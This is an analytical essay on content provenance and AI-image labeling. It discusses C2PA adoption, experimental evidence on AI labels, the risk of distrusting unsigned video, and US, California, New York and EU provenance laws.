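Each company benefits from adopting provenance only if others adopt it too. A photographer who buys a license gets little from it while platforms delete the provenance record, and a platform that displays camera credentials has few signed photos to show. Early supporters can wait years for others to join them. Gregory recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS were calling for a "Proof Mode" on every camera more than a decade ago and discussed the idea with Apple in about 2016.

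A broadcaster may have to replace equipment throughout its building to adopt provenance standards, while a social network that already reads one kind of metadata should be able to read another at much lower cost. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA right away and lack only the will. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, said that labeling is evidently not their highest priority. Andy Parsons of Adobe was more charitable, saying that many platforms do read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users.

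Platforms also risk annoying the people who post. The Verge has reported on labels that misdescribe creators' work. Crude labels could help an attacker discredit a real photo, and they also affect honest photographers, such as one who uses an AI tool to remove a stray cable from a landscape. A label that named the edit would be fairer, but it would take up more space and fewer people would read it.

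### Do viewers use the information?

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested AI labels in two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. A control group saw no label, and everyone else saw one in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to engage with the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

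The first experiment, with 3,223 people and 14 posts, compared four labels modeled on real ones. The second, with 4,356 people and 29 posts, compared labels that explained how the image was made, warned that it could mislead people, or did both.

Labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 moves the average person to about the 40th percentile of those who saw no label, which is a modest change. The size of the drop varied with the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

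The plain AI label had no clear effect on how willing people said they were to share the post. Willingness fell by 0.04 in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither drop was statistically significant. This is disappointing for anyone hoping labels will slow the spread of fakes, but it might reassure a platform worried about losing engagement.

Labels would probably have less effect in a real feed. Participants had only one post to look at, and some still said they had missed the banner at first. The images were also all misleading, so the experiments can't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI label made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones. If labels on pictures have the same effect, the photographer with the stray cable is right to object.

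The evidence is indirect for Helmus's purpose. Even if a warning makes people doubt a fake, a camera's record might not make them trust a real photo. The banners in the experiments were also in plain view, while the camera icon Helmus described shows its details only when someone clicks it. Google is trying to make checking easier, though people still have to suspect a picture enough to ask about it. Google (2026) says that millions of people use the SynthID detector in its Gemini app, and that it is adding Content Credentials checks to Search and Chrome.

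Patchy labeling may mislead people about unlabeled content. Google (2025) states as fact that when only synthetic content carries a label, users wrongly assume that the rest is not AI. Wittenberg and colleagues are more cautious. They extrapolate from research on fact-checkers' warnings, describe the effect as a possibility for AI images, and cite a study that casts doubt on it. If the effect is real, Instagram's few labels would have made the 90 AI images it missed more believable.

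### Should people distrust video without provenance?

Google's approach on the Pixel is to separate media with verifiable proof of how it was made from media without it, rather than sorting media into "AI" and "not AI". Helmus considered a similar division in 2022 and went further, writing that as convincing deepfakes became cheap, media literacy programs "might need to sow mistrust" in video without provenance and promote trust in video that has it. He was talking about the long term and did not recommend starting immediately.

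One objection to Helmus's suggestion is that most genuine video would lack credentials and so be distrusted. Sony's individual customers still can't sign video. Someone who films a police shooting on an old phone has no provenance record, and a witness with a newer phone may lose the record on upload. Officials who wanted to dismiss such footage could cite the missing credential, and a public trained to distrust unsigned video would be inclined to agree. This would increase the liar's dividend that Helmus warned about. Gregory writes that WITNESS began building its own verification tools about fifteen years ago partly because people were calling real footage from places like Syria fake. Arosha Bandara, a researcher at Britain's Open University, described to the Post a "potential dystopia" in which people must distrust all content until someone authenticates it.

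The more genuine videos carry a camera record, the more its absence should count against a video. Suppose a viewer initially thinks a video is equally likely to be real or fake, and fakes never carry a valid record. If 2% of genuine videos reach viewers with a readable record, its absence lowers the chance that the video is real only from 50% to 49.5%. At the 33% from the earlier illustration, the chance falls to 40%. At 95%, it falls to about 5%, and distrust becomes reasonable. Even then, applying this average to people whose phones can't sign videos would be unfair, because their videos would lack a record whether real or fake.

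Helmus would presumably answer the objection by saying that trust in video will decline anyway. He wrote that deepfakes "will inevitably erode this trust," and that the erosion may be a necessary part of a media-literate public. He cites experiments by Vaccari and Chadwick that provide some evidence of this erosion. People who saw deepfakes were more likely to feel uncertain than to be fooled, and their uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media.

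This is a good argument for teaching people not to take video at face value, but a weaker one for teaching them to distrust unsigned video in particular. Teachers could explain that, at 2026 levels of adoption, a missing credential doesn't show whether a video is authentic, and that viewers should look for the original source or other footage of the same event. That would prepare people for deepfakes without giving officials an easy excuse to dismiss a witness's video.

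## What government support did Helmus ask for, and what have governments done?

Helmus asks little of government. In his fifth recommendation, he first calls on C2PA and "other key stakeholders" to expand the rollout of provenance and promote its adoption now that a technical standard exists. He then names the Deepfake Task Force Act, a bill in Congress, as "one potential approach" to promoting adoption further. He adds that continued attention from the White House and Congress could play a critical role in limiting the harm from deepfakes.

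This recommendation would not require anyone to use provenance, and Helmus doesn't ask for public money for it. His fourth recommendation does ask the government to fund verification tools for journalists through an existing federal research program. His survey of pending laws includes the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which would have required clear labels on all deepfakes, but he does not recommend it.

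### The Deepfake Task Force Act

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, led the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Their bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to write a national strategy on deepfakes and set up a temporary task force with experts from government, universities, industry and civil society. The task force would have pursued standards and technologies for "verifying the origin and history of digital content," in the bill's words. It would also have developed tools for people to authenticate their own content, according to the committee's *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Create Task Force at DHS*.

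Portman introduced the bill in July 2021, and the committee approved it within a week. The last action listed in ProPublica's *S.2559* came on May 24, 2022, when the bill went onto the Senate calendar, so it had already stalled when Helmus published his primer in July 2022. It never received a floor vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

The lack of a task force was probably a modest loss. It could have brought companies together and perhaps exposed weak links in the provenance chain earlier, but it could not have forced a social network to keep a photo's provenance record.

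### His doubts about criminal bans

Helmus was more skeptical of laws that punish people for making deepfakes. He pointed out that they offer little protection against deepfakes from other countries and may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Helmus's examples include two state laws from 2019. Texas banned deepfakes intended to injure a candidate or influence an election within 30 days of the vote, and California banned deceptive media about candidates within 60 days. Helmus cites the legal scholar Nina Brown, who notes that the Supreme Court has protected false speech and that the Texas law reportedly targets speech because it is false. He also cites lawyers who feared that California's wording could stop someone from reenacting a true event that nobody had recorded. Another bill would have banned deepfakes made to help commit a crime or a civil wrong. Helmus repeats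 Brown's objection that it would criminalize only conduct that was already criminal.

In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a newer California law against election deepfakes on First Amendment grounds, which supports the free speech concern. Lawmakers have had more success with sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. A European Union ban on AI systems that generate such images took effect on December 2, 2026, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). These images harm their victims even when viewers know they are fake, so a record of their origin would be a poor substitute for a ban.

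Promoting provenance largely avoids the two problems Helmus sees with bans, though he doesn't make this connection himself. It doesn't punish anyone for speech, and because honest sources sign their own content, it doesn't depend on enforcing laws against forgers abroad.

### What federal bodies did next

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI went further than the task force bill by planning for the government to authenticate its own content. The Commerce Department was to report on methods for tracking provenance, marking AI content and detecting it, and then write guidance. The White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they published.

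The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, published the final report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4), in November 2024. The report, which is not binding, surveys the available methods and finds that none is a complete solution. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, including its instruction to draw up rules for agencies.

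In the defense act for fiscal 2024, Congress took a narrower step. It told the Defense Department's media arm to pilot open provenance standards on official photos and video released to the public, and to teach its communications staff about the subject. Because this requirement was in a statute, revoking Biden's order did not end it. Official photos also suit Helmus's purpose well, since the department wants people to believe its pictures and controls most of the steps before release.

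Nine days after the revocation, the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts issued their guidance on Content Credentials. They encouraged organizations to start adopting the technology, especially those handling defense and national security material, but warned that it would not solve the problem alone. Of all the federal measures, this comes closest to what Helmus asked for, because officials promoted the C2PA standard without requiring it.

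Federal policy since then has favored leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. In late September 2026, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed that approach, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

The federal government has also tried to restrain state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a measure that would have discouraged states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California has since expanded its provenance law.

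### California's mandates

California passed the AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. A second law, AB 853, postponed its start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. On September 30, 2026, the governor signed two more amendments, SB 1000 and AB 2713. These are the main duties after those changes:

| Who | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Put a hidden record in AI images, video and audio, and offer a free checking tool | August 2, 2026 |
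| Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Find provenance records, show them to users and not knowingly remove them | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites where people download AI models | Not knowingly offer models that fail to add the hidden record | January 1, 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add a hidden record by default on new devices | January 1, 2028 |

The original act applied only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It also required companies to let users add a visible label, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. SB 1000 removed both provisions with immediate effect. Its text, published by CalMatters, requires the hidden record to name the company and the AI system, give the time and date, carry a unique identifier, and state whether the system created or altered the content.

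Several details of SB 1000 address practical problems with provenance. The legislature found that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, which may explain why it dropped the visible label. The law lets companies send users to a shared checking tool instead of building their own, so one site could eventually replace several, though the law doesn't require this. It also lets companies limit access to a checker to prevent misuse, such as forgers testing their work against it.

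SB 1000 exempts "minor modification", which includes cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes to color. If a photographer used an AI tool to brighten a landscape, the tool would not have to record the edit. Removing a stray cable is not on the list, so the tool would probably have to record that edit.

The platform rules matter more for Helmus's argument because they also cover genuine photos. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), a platform's interface must show whether provenance data identifies a post as AI-made or as captured by a device, and must name the device. The platform must also let users inspect the data on the platform or through a link or download. To the extent technically feasible, it may not knowingly strip the data from anything people upload or download.

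That would prohibit much of the stripping that The Washington Post found in 2025. A platform would have trouble defending a claim that it had not "knowingly" removed a record that its compression software discarded, because the same law requires it to look for such records.

Platforms only have to handle data that follows, or is compatible with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA's records should qualify, but Apple's Reference Image is the company's own system, so a platform could probably ignore it. An iPhone owner might therefore gain nothing from the new rules unless Apple also supports C2PA.

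The device rule comes closest to Helmus's condition that provenance be switched on when someone takes the picture. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.3*, the record must name the manufacturer and the device and give the time and date. The rule applies only to devices first produced for sale in California from 2028. If people replace their phones every four years, it would cover at most half the phones in use by the end of 2029.

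The section also doesn't explicitly require a digital signature. Ordinary photo metadata has long recorded the camera and the time, and anyone can edit it. A manufacturer might argue that such metadata would satisfy the requirement. If regulators agreed, the rule would add little to what cameras already do.

State and local officials can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. One violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which a large platform could easily afford. The total would be far higher if courts counted each photo stripped of its provenance data as its own violation.

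### New York and the European Union

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, proposed similar duties in his Stop Deepfakes Act in 2025. The bill would require AI companies to attach provenance data to their output and prohibit social networks from removing it.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and organizations that publish deepfakes to disclose them. The marking requirement covers images, video, audio and, unlike California's, text.

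Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, even though the EU had put penalties for high-risk AI systems on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The delay came from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June. The package also gave AI systems already on the market until December 2, 2026, to comply with the marking duty (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that don't comply now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, Jarovsky writes.

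A code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking duty. They can choose whether to sign the code, but the duty applies either way. An early draft called for several kinds of marking together, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method was reliable enough. The chairs of the group that negotiated the marking rules said California's act had been "instrumental" in their work, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). (Becker is the state senator behind SB 1000. The law's actual start date was August 2.)

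Article 50 carries larger fines than California's law but does less for the photographers Helmus had in mind. It covers identifying AI content and doesn't require cameras to sign genuine pictures or platforms to preserve their provenance records. Ball complains that it may not help viewers much either, because a company can comply by using a mark that software can read but most people have no way to check.

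### Should the law require provenance?

Sam Gregory of WITNESS wants provenance to remain opt-in because people could be in danger if a file revealed too much about them. In 2021 he and his colleague Jacobo Castellanos warned that governments could use systems like C2PA to make journalists identify themselves or to enforce laws that restrict speech.

Bores argues that credentials become useful only once they are the default. He compares them to HTTPS, the secure connection that most websites now use. A site without it looks suspicious. Missing credentials mean little until most genuine videos carry them, which supports his argument. An opt-in system is unlikely to reach that point, because most people never change their settings.

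The HTTPS comparison doesn't show that a mandate is necessary, though. HTTPS spread largely because browser makers began warning users about insecure sites and a nonprofit gave away the certificates sites needed. A few big platforms could put similar pressure on camera makers and AI companies by displaying credentials prominently. They have had years to do this, which is a fair argument for regulating the platforms first.

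California's device rule falls between the two positions. The record is on by default, but the law describes it as an option for the user, which suggests that people can turn it off. The law doesn't require the record to include a name or location. This answers part of Gregory's concern, but a protester has to know about the setting before taking the picture, and a government elsewhere could order manufacturers to prevent users from turning the record off.

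The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, objects that watermark mandates require more than the technology can yet do. California's law is open to this criticism because it calls for a hidden record that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", and researchers have removed watermarks almost perfectly. The legislature found that provenance technology "is still developing" and limited the duty to what is technically feasible. This limit spares companies from having to do the impossible but leaves them unsure what the law requires.

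The objection is much weaker against the platform rules, since reading a signed record and keeping it attached to a file is routine engineering. It may be strongest against the device rule, even though Mercatus directs it at watermarks. People have already bypassed the safeguards in phones and cameras. A 2028 deadline could push manufacturers to sell millions of devices with weak protection, which forgers could then easily use to make fakes look authentic.

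Bilva Chandra proposes combining enforceable rules for companies with choice for individuals. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, argues that voluntary commitments cannot hold companies accountable. She wrote the paper alone, a month before her joint paper with Helmus appeared. Helmus and Gregory were among the reviewers of her solo paper, but that does not mean they endorsed its proposals.

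Chandra wants NIST to lead work on standards for provenance and watermarks, including what counts as a robust watermark and how to store provenance data securely. Companies would try out the standards with NIST before Congress wrote them into law, which would partly address the Mercatus objection. Platforms would then have to give users easy access to provenance or watermark information on AI images, especially political and sexual ones, but could decide how to display it. Large platforms would also report twice a year on harmful AI images and how many they had removed.

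Chandra suggests that the standards could require provenance features to be opt-in for individuals. She accepts that platforms have long deleted metadata partly to protect privacy, and wants users to choose whether it stays attached.

Her plan goes well beyond Helmus's request for promotion and coordination, but it is narrower than California's law because it would not require cameras to sign genuine photos. It also depends on Congress, which has not passed such a law. California's platform rules take effect in January 2027 and will be an early test of her view that platforms need a legal requirement. Reporters could repeat the Post's experiment with a signed photo to see whether its record survives.
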